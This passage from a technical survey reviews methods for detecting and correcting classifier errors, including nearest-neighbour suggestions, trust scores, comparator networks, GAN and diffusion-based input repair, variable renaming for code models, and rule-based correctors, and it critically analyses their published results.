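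### When the neighbours disagree with the network

Papernot and Frosst write in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that the label from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors can differ from the network's, typically when the network was wrong or uncertain. The method can therefore serve as an error detector that raises an alarm whenever the two labels differ and suggests the neighbours' label. Accepting every suggestion gives the same labels as using Deep k-Nearest Neighbors alone, so the net gain is that method's accuracy minus the network's.

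| Dataset | Original network | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The gains on SVHN and GTSRB are about as small as SelfChecker's gains with ten classes. Papernot and McDaniel don't report how often the two labels differ, so the hit rate is unknown.

Some correct suggestions also count as mistakes because the dataset's own label is wrong. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where the neighbours gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one. They found an MNIST 4 recorded as a 9 and an SVHN 5 recorded as a 1, among others.

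An alarm could depend on credibility instead of disagreement. When the digit network received images of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the average top softmax score was 33%. For the house-number network, photographs of animals and objects had an average credibility of 15% and an average top softmax score of 52%. Low credibility can therefore indicate that none of the classes fits and that no suggestion is worth making. SelfChecker's votes can't indicate this, because every layer infers some class for every input.

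The neighbours' labels were correct much more often for some adversarial images. The table shows the accuracy on attacked images before and after Papernot and McDaniel replaced the network's labels. FGSM changes an image in one step, and BIM changes it in many small steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack also reduced the corrected accuracy in Roth and colleagues' noise test.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
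|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

In the early layers, many neighbours of an attacked image still belong to its true class, and the wrong class dominates only closer to the output. This seems especially true of Carlini-Wagner images. Under BIM, though, more than 80% of the suggested labels were wrong on every dataset, so a detector would do better to raise an alarm without suggesting one.

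An attacker who knows the method can target the first layer, so that the image has the wrong neighbours from the start. This changed the label for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images, although Papernot and McDaniel argue that many of the altered digits were ambiguous even to people. Sitawarin and Wagner later improved the attack, but Papernot and Frosst reply that the resulting images still had low credibility. If so, the detector can still flag an attacked image even when the label it suggests is useless.

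### The class named by the trust score

The trust score needs only two distances. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first discard a fraction of the training examples in each class, choosing those furthest from their neighbours, because these may be outliers. For a new input, they measure the distance to the nearest remaining example in each class and calculate

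trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the prediction / distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the misread 6 is 5 units from the nearest 1, 3 units from the nearest 6 and 7 units from the nearest 4. The network predicted "1", so the trust score is 3/5 = 0.6. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

Jiang and colleagues use the score only as a warning, but calculating its numerator requires finding the nearest other class. That class, here "6", could serve as the suggested label with no extra computation, though they didn't test how often it is right. Later work also treats the score as a measure of reliability. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses it to estimate how far down the softmax ranking the true label is, and *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) develops another neighbour-based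 method for producing a trustworthiness score.

If a detector replaces the prediction whenever the score is below 1, it always outputs the nearest class, which makes it a nearest-neighbour classifier. As with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, this raises accuracy only if that classifier is more accurate than the network. A lower threshold, such as 0.7, would limit replacement to inputs where the other class is clearly closer. A threshold above 1 makes little sense, because the detector would sometimes replace the prediction with a class that is further away.

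Jiang and colleagues assume that if an input is closer to one class's typical examples than to another's by a certain margin, the first class is more probable. They prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently low score then means that the prediction is not the most probable class. The same assumption implies that the nearest other class is more probable than the prediction, so switching to it would raise expected accuracy. But a third class only slightly further away could be more probable than either. The proof also doesn't help with ambiguous inputs, for which even the most probable class may be wrong.

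The assumption seems to be the weak point for images. The trust score found errors better than the classifiers' own confidence did on five small datasets with relatively few measurements per example. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Its advantage also shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. If distances don't identify wrong predictions any better than softmax scores, there is little reason to expect the nearest other class to be a much better suggestion than the second-ranked label.

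### Training a network to compare the examples

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, keep the softmax scores and use similar examples to adjust them. For each of the ten classes with the highest scores, they retrieve the training image nearest to the input. A second network, the comparator, receives the input and one retrieved image and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether they show the same class. The new score of each class is

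new score = softmax score × comparator score.

The class with the highest new score becomes the label. The misread 6 has softmax scores of 84% for "1" and 11% for "6". If the comparator gives 0.05 to the nearest 1 and 0.90 to the nearest 6, the new scores are 0.042 and 0.099, and the label changes to "6". If it instead gives 0.20 to the nearest 1, the new score for "1" is 0.168 and the label stays "1". The label changes to "6" only if the comparator's score for the nearest 6 is more than 84/11, or about 7.6, times its score for the nearest 1.

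Nguyen and colleagues train the comparator on pairs of training images. They form matching pairs by pairing each image with the ten nearest images of the same class. For non-matching pairs, they use the nearest image from each wrong class among the network's top ten predictions, so the comparator has to learn to distinguish classes that the network is likely to confuse. When they used random wrong classes instead, the final accuracy on birds fell from 88.59% to 86.55%.

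They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, 196 car models and 120 dog breeds. The table shows the results for their most accurate network on each dataset. The third column is the gain in accuracy divided by the original error rate. The last two columns are calculated from the networks' top-2 and top-10 accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy before → after | Net share of errors corrected | Errors with the right label second | Errors with the right label in the top ten |
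|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.83% → 88.59% | 19% | 51% | 90% |
| Cars | 89.73% → 91.06% | 13% | 63% | 94% |
| Dogs | 85.82% → 86.31% | 3% | 62% | 96% |

These gains are much larger than SelfChecker's average of 0.138 points. On birds and cars, they are also far larger than the variation between training runs (0.17 and 0.15 points, respectively). On the bird test set, the method produced about 160 more correct labels among 5,794. As with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the published figures aren't enough to calculate the hit rate.

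The last two columns show how much room for improvement remains. The right label was nearly always in the list that the comparator reordered, but the comparator often failed to move it to the top. The second-ranked label was right for 51% to 63% of errors, even with 120 to 200 classes. SelfChecker's derived hit rates were 13% to 34% on every dataset except MNIST. The datasets differ, and errors between similar birds or cars may be unusually easy to correct with the second-ranked label, but the gap makes the missing comparison with that label look more serious.

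The comparator can't replace the softmax scores altogether. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked the ten classes by the comparator alone, accuracy on dogs fell from 85.82% to 83.39%. The two networks seem to make different mistakes, so multiplying their scores gives higher accuracy than using either score alone.

Weaker networks gained more, but these gains are less relevant to error correction. One bird classifier improved from 60.22% to 83.60% when Nguyen and colleagues paired it with a comparator built from a much better network, first trained on a large collection of nature photographs. The comparator alone reached 84.38%, so most of this improvement comes from adding a better network. Accuracy rose from 82.40% to 88.45% with a vision transformer, but by only 0.10 points with NTS-Net, a specialized classifier that was already 87.04% accurate.

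### Showing the examples to people

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether retrieved images help people notice wrong predictions. They showed each participant 30 bird photographs, each with a predicted species and five training images, and asked whether the prediction was right. One group saw five images of the predicted species, while the other saw one image from each of the five most probable species. About 60 people took part, none selected for knowledge of birds.

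| Examples shown | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 77.72% | 90.99% | 54.55% |
| Five most probable species | 50.69% | 79.78% | 64.58% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions. The wrong species often looks like the right one, so five pictures of it can make the prediction seem correct. Seeing alternative species as well helped people catch over twice as many errors, but it also led them to reject about twice as many correct predictions.

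The overall improvement depends on the researchers' choice to draw from equal pools of right and wrong predictions. In normal use, this classifier is right 88.59% of the time. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, 83% of their decisions would be right with examples of the predicted species and 76% with examples of five species. In both groups, only about 24% of the rejected predictions would be wrong. People might behave differently when errors are rare, and catching more errors may be worth the extra false alarms in fields such as medicine. But the experiment doesn't show that the alternatives would improve overall accuracy in normal use.

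The study does not measure how well people correct errors either, because participants could only accept or reject the prediction. To test the examples as suggestions, the researchers would also have to ask participants which of the five species was correct.

Retrieved examples may be more useful for explaining why a prediction went wrong. Papernot and McDaniel examined an ImageNet classifier's prediction of "basketball" for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players on grass. A reviewer seeing these images could guess that the ball and the background had influenced the prediction, although similarity alone doesn't prove it.

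### Which layer and which distance

Which training examples count as neighbours depends on the layer the detector searches and how it measures similarity. In an early layer, two images may be neighbours because they share colours and simple shapes. Near the output, the neighbours of a misclassified image tend to belong to the class the network wrongly predicted. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors combines the neighbours from all the layers, while Nguyen and colleagues search only the last convolutional layer and rely on the comparator to spot what the search missed.

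There is little evidence about which layer works best. Jiang and colleagues write that later layers generally work better, but the choice of layer made little difference in their image experiments. They tried only the raw output scores and the layer just before them, so the experiments don't show whether earlier layers would help.

The distance measure mattered far more in the bird experiments. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the comparator with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two activation vectors, and ranked the top ten classes by it alone. Accuracy was 60.20%, compared with 87.72% for the trained comparator used in the same way. Yet a vote among the 20 most similar training images, using cosine similarity on the same layer, was 85.46% accurate. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why the vote was so much more accurate than the ranking by cosine similarity. Perhaps a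 single nearest image represents its class unreliably, which would also be a problem for the trust score.

Even the 20-image vote was slightly less accurate than the network on birds, cars and dogs. Replacing the network's label whenever the two disagreed would therefore have lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Without a trained comparator, similar examples have so far produced small gains at best on unaltered images.

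### Whether the search is too slow

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors suggests alternative labels, but argue that it can't scale to large datasets and models because finding nearest neighbours takes a lot of computation. This is a fair objection to an exact search, which compares the input with every training example. In Nguyen and colleagues' timings, each additional 1,000 training images added about 1.6 to 2.7 milliseconds per input. At that rate, a million images would add about 1.6 to 2.7 seconds per input.

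SelfChecker's density estimates have the same problem, however. A neighbour search can avoid most of the comparisons, because distant examples don't affect the result.

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing to find neighbours. The method groups the stored vectors so that similar ones are likely to land together, then compares the input only with vectors in matching groups. It can miss some true neighbours, but a few missing labels out of 75 should rarely change the most common one. Jiang and colleagues also note that an approximate search would work for the trust score. To save time on larger datasets, they shortened the activation vectors to 20 numbers and found similar performance.

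Storage may be a bigger obstacle for methods that use every layer. At four bytes per number, storing 65,536 activations from one early layer for each of 40,000 training images takes about 10 gigabytes. The averaged output of the last convolutional layer in ResNet-50 has only 2,048 numbers, so a million images would need about 8 gigabytes.

A trained comparator takes more time to run than the search. Nguyen and colleagues needed 64.55 seconds to process 1,000 bird images, including 9.70 seconds for the search and 46.04 for the comparator. Skipping classes with a softmax score below 1% cut the total to 28.95 seconds and reduced accuracy by only 0.08 points. Randomly discarding two thirds of the stored training images also had almost no effect on accuracy.

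Using a large pretrained model doesn't necessarily require a large search either. The best bird classifier was pretrained on a much larger collection, but the method searched only the 5,994 labelled bird images. A task with millions of labelled examples would be a harder test. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved neighbours from ImageNet, but only for one layer, and they didn't report how long it took. The objection therefore no longer rules out neighbour-based suggestions in principle, but these experiments don't show how fast or accurate the suggestions would be with millions of examples.

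## Classifying a repaired version of the input

A classifier may fail on an image only because of something unusual about it, such as blur, an odd pen stroke or an attacker's changes. If a detector replaces the image with a similar one that is more typical of the training data, the same classifier may label the replacement correctly. The detector then suggests that new label, and the classifier stays unchanged. In two examples from Xiao and colleagues, a network classified a 7 with a crooked middle line as "1" and a blurry 2 as "6", but classified cleaned-up versions of both correctly.

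The new prediction can also be the same as the old one, which makes false alarms less costly. A false alarm now spoils a correct label only if the repaired image gets a different label. If this happens for a share s of the false alarms, the formula for replacing labels becomes

net gain = N × [(1−a)Th − aFs].

In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, the detector raised 600 justified alarms and 180 false ones. If half of the falsely flagged images keep their correct label after repair, only 90 correct labels are lost, and the break-even hit rate falls from 30% to 15%.

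### Searching a generator for the nearest image

SelfChecker++ raises alarms using the same hidden-layer votes as SelfChecker, but it suggests labels by classifying repaired images. It makes these images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real training images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, so the generated images come to resemble the training data. Xiao and colleagues give both networks a structure similar to the classifier's, so that a better architecture can't explain any improvement.

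To repair an image x, SelfChecker++ looks for the z that minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the two images. It starts from a random z, calculates which small change to z would reduce the difference fastest, and makes that change. It takes 200 such steps from each of two random starting points and keeps the closest image it finds. The classifier then labels this image. The search follows an earlier defence called Defense-GAN.

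An attacker's changes form a pattern that doesn't occur in the training data. The generator hasn't learned to produce such patterns, so G(z), its closest image to the input x, should lack them. But the search for G(z) compares only pixels, so G(z) may show a different class from x.

### Results on attacked images

Xiao and colleagues tested the repairs on the same 12 mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images that they used for the layer-vote suggestions. They used ConvNet for MNIST and FMNIST, and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They don't state the proportions of the mixtures, but about half of the images were probably ordinary. ConvNet correctly classifies 92% of ordinary FMNIST images, and it correctly classified 45–48% of the images in the FMNIST mixtures, as expected if half were ordinary and the attacks fooled it on nearly all of the adversarial ones.

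The table shows the accuracy for each dataset, averaged over the four attack methods.

| Dataset | Network alone | Layer-vote suggestions | Repair after an alarm | Repair of every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.6% | 54.5% | 83.9% | 73.4% |
| FMNIST | 46.3% | 48.8% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 27.2% |
| Average | 48.68% | 51.20% | 69.57% | 55.27% |

Repairing the flagged images raised average accuracy by 20.89 percentage points, compared with 2.52 points for the layer votes. However, three of the 12 results behind this average are inconsistent with the published alarm rates. On the MNIST mixture with PGD attacks, the network classified 53.05% of images correctly, and the alarm caught 39.83% of its errors, or 18.7% of all images. Since SelfChecker++ repairs only flagged images, accuracy could reach at most 71.8% even if every suggestion were right, but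 the published figure is 89.20%. Two other MNIST results exceed the highest possible values by less than two points. Reducing all three results to those values lowers the average to 67.8%, so repair still does far better than voting.

We can calculate the hit rates for the nine consistent results only as ranges, because we don't know how many false alarms changed a label. They are 19–31% on CIFAR-10, 32–75% on FMNIST and 81–83% on the remaining MNIST mixture. The layer votes, with the same alarms, had hit rates of 6–22% across the 12 mixtures.

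Nearly all the errors in these mixtures come from attacks, and Xiao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for repaired ordinary images. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether repair corrects ordinary misclassifications.

It doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the defence either. The claim that the transformation makes the classifier "immune to adversarial attacks" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. An informed attacker could look for images that raise no alarm, or images whose nearest generated neighbour belongs to the wrong class. Roth and colleagues' noise-based correction was much less accurate against this kind of attacker.

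### Why the alarm comes first

On CIFAR-10, repairing every image cut accuracy from 48.2% to 27.2%. Xiao and colleagues explain that the generator reproduces common features of the training data and loses rarer ones that the classifier relies on. Small colour photographs vary far more than digits, so the generator probably can't reproduce most of them closely. Repairing only the images flagged by the alarm protects correct predictions from this loss. On FMNIST, where the generator seems to lose less, using the alarm improved accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over repairing every image.

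The alarm also saves time, because only images that raise it need the search for z. Checking and repairing one image took 67.9 milliseconds for ConvNet, 180.17 for VGG-16 and 258.75 for ResNet-20, and the search took up most of this time. For ResNet-20, the check took 42.63 milliseconds and the search 217.26, so if one image in 20 raises an alarm, the average is about 53 milliseconds per image. Xiao and colleagues consider the times acceptable for medical diagnosis and airport screening, but write that real-time uses such as driving need lower latency. Using more steps or starting points made the search much slower and only slightly more accurate.

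### Replacing the image with a training example

InputReflector, an earlier tool from much the same group, replaces an unusual input with a real training image instead of a generated one. Xiao, Sun and colleagues designed it for inputs that people can still recognize but look different from the training data, such as blurred or brightened photographs (*Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production*, 2021).

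The tool first sorts inputs into ordinary, shifted and out-of-distribution groups. A network turns each image into a shorter vector, and the tool measures the distance from the new image's vector to the nearest one in the training data. Training uses normal, blurred and extremely blurred images, and pushes the extremely blurred ones furthest from the normal ones. Two thresholds, say 2 and 6, separate the groups. A normal image of the digit 6 at a distance of 1 counts as ordinary and keeps the classifier's prediction. A blurred image of the digit at a distance of 4 counts as shifted and goes to the next step. A picture of a shoe at a distance of 9 counts as out-of-distribution, and the tool can discard it without suggesting a label.

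For shifted images, InputReflector uses a second network that produces vectors designed to reflect class. The network learns to place each image closer to the furthest image of its own class than to the nearest image of another class, by a set margin. InputReflector then finds the training image closest to the new one and returns that image's recorded label, without running the classifier on it. This makes the tool a nearest-neighbour method with a trained distance, although its designers describe it as transforming the input. They also describe the tool as treating the classifier as a black box, but both added networks are built on the classifier's feature layers.

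Xiao and colleagues tested the tool on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10 with three networks and four kinds of image shift: blur, brightness, contrast and zoom. It recognized 77.19% of the shifted images, a figure that doesn't include mistakes on ordinary images. With a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of shifted images, it would also flag about 43% of ordinary ones. The paper reports that the tool corrected 77.50% of the shifted images it recognized.

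On mixtures of ordinary and shifted images, accuracy rose from 50.08% to 84.63%, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and network. The published improvement of 34.55% is in percentage points, and the relative improvement is 69%.

| Transformation | Classifier alone | Classifier retrained with blurred images | InputReflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 50.8% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| Brightness | 49.5% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
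| Contrast | 49.6% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Zoom | 50.4% | 82.8% | 82.5% |
| Average | 50.08% | 84.02% | 84.63% |

The classifier's accuracy is low because of how the researchers designed the test. For each image, they increased the transformation until the classifier began to fail, then used the result as a shifted image. A camera that produces slightly blurry pictures would cause far fewer errors, so there would be much less to correct.

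Retraining the classifier with blurred images worked almost as well as InputReflector, and it requires no search when the classifier is in use. InputReflector had an advantage when the researchers added adversarial images to the training data. Retraining then reduced average accuracy on ordinary images from 92.0% to 89.9%, while InputReflector raised it to 92.5%. This gain of about 0.5 points is small, but larger than SelfChecker's average gain of 0.14 points with ten classes. However, some of the networks SelfChecker was tested on were weaker, and its largest gain, 1.34 points, was for one that was only 81.62% accurate.

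### Repairing images with diffusion models

More recent methods mostly repair images with diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic images by removing varying amounts of random noise from training images. To repair an unusual image, these methods add noise to hide the corruption, then use the model to remove the noise step by step. *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) applies this process to attacked images before passing them to an unchanged classifier.

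Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, use it for blur, bad weather and other natural corruptions. The noisy version of an image x is

noisy image = √ᾱ × x + √(1−ᾱ) × random noise,

where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the method adds more noise. With too little noise, the corruption survives. With too much, the noise hides the object as well, and the model may fill in a different one. To preserve the object, the method, called DDA, compares low-resolution versions of the original and the repaired image at every step and moves the repaired image closer to the original. This keeps the overall shapes while the fine detail changes.

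DDA uses no alarm and averages the classifier's scores for the original and repaired versions of every image. The misread 6 had scores of 84% for "1" and 11% for "6". If the repaired image scores 5% for "1" and 90% for "6", the averages are 44.5% and 50.5%, and the label changes to "6". If it scores 25% and 70%, the averages are 54.5% and 40.5%, and the label stays "1". A confident prediction therefore changes only if the classifier strongly prefers another class for the repaired image.

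Gao and colleagues compared DDA with DiffPure, which was designed for attacked images and uses neither the low-resolution comparison nor the averaging. The table shows accuracy on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | No repair | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 24.8% | 40.0% |
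| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 28.8% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 28.9% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 32.7% | 49.4% |

DDA helped all five classifiers, and DiffPure made all five worse. The better a classifier handled corrupted images on its own, the less it gained from DDA and the more it lost with DiffPure. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) offers a likely explanation. Classifiers often train on rotated or recoloured copies of images, which teaches them to recognize unfamiliar versions. Diffusion models usually don't, because they would then generate unnatural pictures. As a result, diffusion models push an unfamiliar image towards the nearest training images even when the classifier could have recognized it unaided.

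Repaired images can also differ from real ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a method called SDA that trains the classifier further on synthetic images to prepare it for these differences. Raman, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Down the Noise*, likewise combine repair with updates to the classifier, and report accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images 18% higher on average than the best method that changes only the input. Both methods lose the main convenience of repair, which is leaving the classifier unchanged. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) keeps the classifier fixed and repairs its raw output scores together with the input.

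### A convincing image of the wrong class

The most serious failure is a repair that produces a clean, typical image of the wrong class. Suppose the misread 6 has a loop so narrow that the digit is little more than a single stroke. The generator may match its pixels more closely with a 1 than with a 6. The repaired image is then a very good 1, and the classifier labels it "1" with more confidence than before.

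Repair can make an image look more like the wrong class, and this is probably more likely with ordinary mistakes than with attacked images. An attacked image of a 6 still has nearly the same pixels as the original. An ordinary mistake often happens because the image resembles another class, and moving it towards the training data can increase that resemblance. High accuracy on repaired adversarial images is therefore weak evidence that repair would help with ordinary errors.

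*DiffAug* (2023), which uses diffusion models to create extra training images, describes the same problem. With more noise, some altered pictures of a dog no longer show a dog. When the model removes the noise in one step, pictures that have changed class also tend to look worse, so poor image quality gives some warning. Removing it in many steps can produce better pictures, but one of the wrong class may then look as good as one of the right class.

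A high softmax score for the repaired image does not prove that the repair worked. A person reviewing the alarm should see the original and repaired images side by side, because the repaired image alone could be convincing but wrong.

Producing several repairs might reveal the problem if the classifier labels them differently. *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) generates several repairs at once and uses the classifier's own predictions to steer them. It reports better accuracy on ImageNet-C than a baseline without this steering. But if the classifier is confidently wrong from the start, steering by its predictions could pull the repairs towards the wrong class.

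### Renaming variables in source code

Renaming a variable throughout a program to an unused name doesn't change what the program does. In *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023) use this repair to correct the predictions of classifiers that label programs by what they do, who wrote them or what defects they contain. In one example, a classifier labelled a bubble sort program "selection sort", apparently because of a variable called "a1_selection". Renaming the variable to "count" corrected the label.

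The tool CodeDenoise first makes several copies of a program and renames one identifier, such as a variable, in each. If the most common prediction for the copies differs from the original prediction, it flags the original prediction as a likely error. It then ranks the program's identifiers by how much attention the classifier gives them and renames them in that order. A language model trained on correctly classified programs proposes each new name. As soon as the predicted label changes, CodeDenoise stops and suggests the new label. If the label stays the same, it keeps the new name only if the score for the original label has fallen.

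In tests of 18 classifiers, CodeDenoise corrected 22.39% of errors and turned 0.07% of correct predictions into errors. Average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.0%, and a repair took 0.48 seconds on average. The 22.39% is a share of all errors, including those that raised no alarm, so the hit rate must be at least this high. The three classifiers that identify a program's author each made only ten errors on 66 programs, so one more correction would raise a classifier's result by ten percentage points. Renaming may also remove evidence in this task, since a programmer's choice of names can help identify them.

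The alarm is essential here too. When Tian and colleagues ran CodeDenoise on every program for the three defect classifiers, it made 13.32% of correct predictions wrong, compared with 0.28% when it repaired only flagged programs. These classifiers are about 84% accurate, so without the alarm, about 11 of every 100 programs would lose a correct label. To break even, the repairs would have to correct roughly 70% of the errors. Correct labels are lost even though the repairs preserve each program's meaning, because CodeDenoise accepts the first label that differs from the original, whether or not it is correct.

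In *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) report larger gains in preliminary tests on detecting security vulnerabilities. Rewriting programs raised the accuracy of one classifier, CodeBERT, from 63.36% to 71.52%, but took 50 to 59 seconds per program. Changing CodeBERT's internal representation of the program instead raised accuracy to 76.75% and took two to three seconds. Rathnasuriya and Yang write that both kinds of change preserved what the programs do. This is easy to check for rewritten code, but harder for a changed internal representation, which can't be run.

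They also tested four common uncertainty measures as alarms for this task, using two larger models. The AUROCs were only 56–62%, not much better than random guessing. With alarms this weak, many of the programs sent for repair would be ones the classifier had labelled correctly.

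## Training a separate corrector

A corrector can also learn from the classifier's past mistakes. Its designers collect labelled examples, check which ones the classifier gets wrong, and train a second program to recognize and relabel such cases, without changing the classifier. The second program can be a short list of rules or another neural network, and it doesn't necessarily need access to the classifier's hidden layers.

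### Rules that erase a label and assign another

Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, use rules to correct networks that work out how someone is travelling from a series of GPS positions. The classes are walk, bike, bus, drive and train. Each rule combines a predicted class with conditions, which are yes-or-no facts about the input. A detection rule has the form

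error ← the prediction is i, and at least one of the conditions c₁, c₂, … holds.

It erases the predicted class and leaves the label "unknown". A correction rule then assigns a new class j:

class j ← (the prediction is r₁ and condition q₁ holds), or (the prediction is r₂ and condition q₂ holds), or ….

The conditions come from two sources outside the network. One is speed, since a journey much faster than any walk in the training data is unlikely to be a walk. The other is a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class, so a condition might be that the bus classifier outputs "yes".

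Xi and colleagues learn each detection rule by maximizing precision, the share of the network's predictions of a class that are correct. Erasing labels can lower recall, the share of real members of the class that the network finds, so they cap the loss of recall at a chosen amount ε. If the data contain 1,000 real walks and ε is 2%, the rule for "walk" may erase at most 20 correct predictions.

Suppose the network predicts "walk" 1,000 times and is right 800 times. Three conditions are available.

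| Condition | Wrong "walk" predictions it covers | Correct ones it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than any training walk | 60 | 0 |
| Bus classifier answers "yes" | 40 | 15 |
| Bike classifier answers "yes" | 90 | 30 |

At each step, the learning procedure adds the condition that most increases the number of errors covered without exceeding the limit. The bike condition covers the most errors but would exceed the limit by erasing 30 correct predictions, so the procedure starts with the speed condition. It then adds the bus condition, which covers 40 errors. If the speed condition already covers 15 of those, the finished rule erases 85 wrong predictions and 15 correct ones. Precision rises from 80% to 87% (785 out of 900), and recall falls from 80% to 78.5%.

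For the correction rule, suppose 30 of the 55 journeys covered by the bus condition were by bus. Relabelling all 55 as "bus" would correct 30 labels and spoil 15. The procedure still rejects this rule if the network's own "bus" predictions are right 70% of the time, because only 55% of the new labels would be right. It protects the precision of each class rather than maximizing the number of correct labels.

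### When a rule can improve the classifier

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, work out when such rules help. Let P be the precision for a class, s the share of its predictions that meet the condition, and e the share of those predictions that are wrong. Erasing them changes precision by

s/(1−s) × [e − (1−P)].

In the example, s is 0.10, e is 0.85 and P is 0.80, so precision rises by 0.111 × 0.65, or 7.2 percentage points. The formula doesn't assume that the conditions are independent of each other or of the errors. For precision to rise, predictions that meet the condition must be wrong more often than the class's predictions are on average.

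Erasing the labels that meet a condition raises precision if those labels are wrong even slightly more often than the class's predictions overall. For example, if 20% of "walk" predictions are wrong, erasing those that meet a condition under which 21% are wrong raises precision, although 79% of the alarms are false. Erasing labels can't raise recall, and it lowers recall whenever it removes a correct prediction.

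Correcting a label requires more than detecting an error. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling inputs to a different class can raise that class's precision only if those inputs belong to it more often than the inputs the classifier had already assigned to it. They also point out that even a good error detector may leave no better label to suggest, because the original class can be probably wrong and still be the most probable one.

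The running example is a car classifier that outputs both a make and a country. If it outputs "toyota" and "us" together, one rule erases "toyota" and another assigns "dodge". Suppose 100 cars trigger the rules, and 40 are Toyotas, 30 are Dodges and 30 are Fords. The first rule is right to erase "toyota" 60% of the time, but relabelling every car as a Dodge corrects 30 labels and spoils 40. The new label is correct for 50% of the cars that were originally mislabelled, and breaking even would require 67%.

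The car example uses the classifier's own labels as a condition. Shakarian and colleagues also list domain knowledge and the outputs of other models as sources. They suggest that contradictions between labels should remain useful when the data change, since at least one of two incompatible labels must be wrong whatever the input looks like. But the contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong, as the car may be a Toyota with the wrong country label.

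### Rules for journeys and metal prices

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on three networks. LRCN, the best published network for the task, combines convolutional layers with layers that process a sequence step by step. LRCNa adds an attention mechanism to LRCN. The third is a plain convolutional network. Earlier studies had put parts of the same journey in both the training and test data, so Xi and colleagues used a split without this overlap.

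| Network | Justified share of alarms | True positive rate | Accuracy without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% → 76.3% |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% → 76.0% |
| Convolutional network | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% → 75.5% |

The gains of 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points are larger than most of SelfChecker's, but small given the detection results. LRCNa misclassifies 24.9% of journeys. If the rules found 94.1% of those errors with almost no false alarms, even replacing each flagged label with a random choice among the other four classes would raise accuracy by nearly six points. Either most erased predictions never received a new label, or the two experiments used different settings. The paper doesn't specify which, so the hit rate is unknown. Shakarian and colleagues acknowledge that detection often seems easier than correction with these rules.

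Xi and colleagues also trained the networks without any examples of walking or driving, then tested them on all five classes. Rules learned from the same incomplete data improved accuracy by 6.4% to 8.5%. These rules can't suggest a class that was missing from that data, and Xi and colleagues attribute the improvement to detection. Such an improvement seems to require counting "unknown" as a correct answer, which is reasonable for detecting errors but doesn't give the user a label.

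Adding 20% of the examples from the missing classes to the data for learning rules raised accuracy to 65% for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%. The rules were then learned from labelled examples that the networks had not been trained on, so it would be useful to know how accurate the networks would have been after training on those examples too.

The same kind of rule can combine several classifiers. In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) predict whether a metal's price will jump or fall sharply the next day. One of their learned rules changes "no spike" to "spike" whenever a particular second network predicts a spike.

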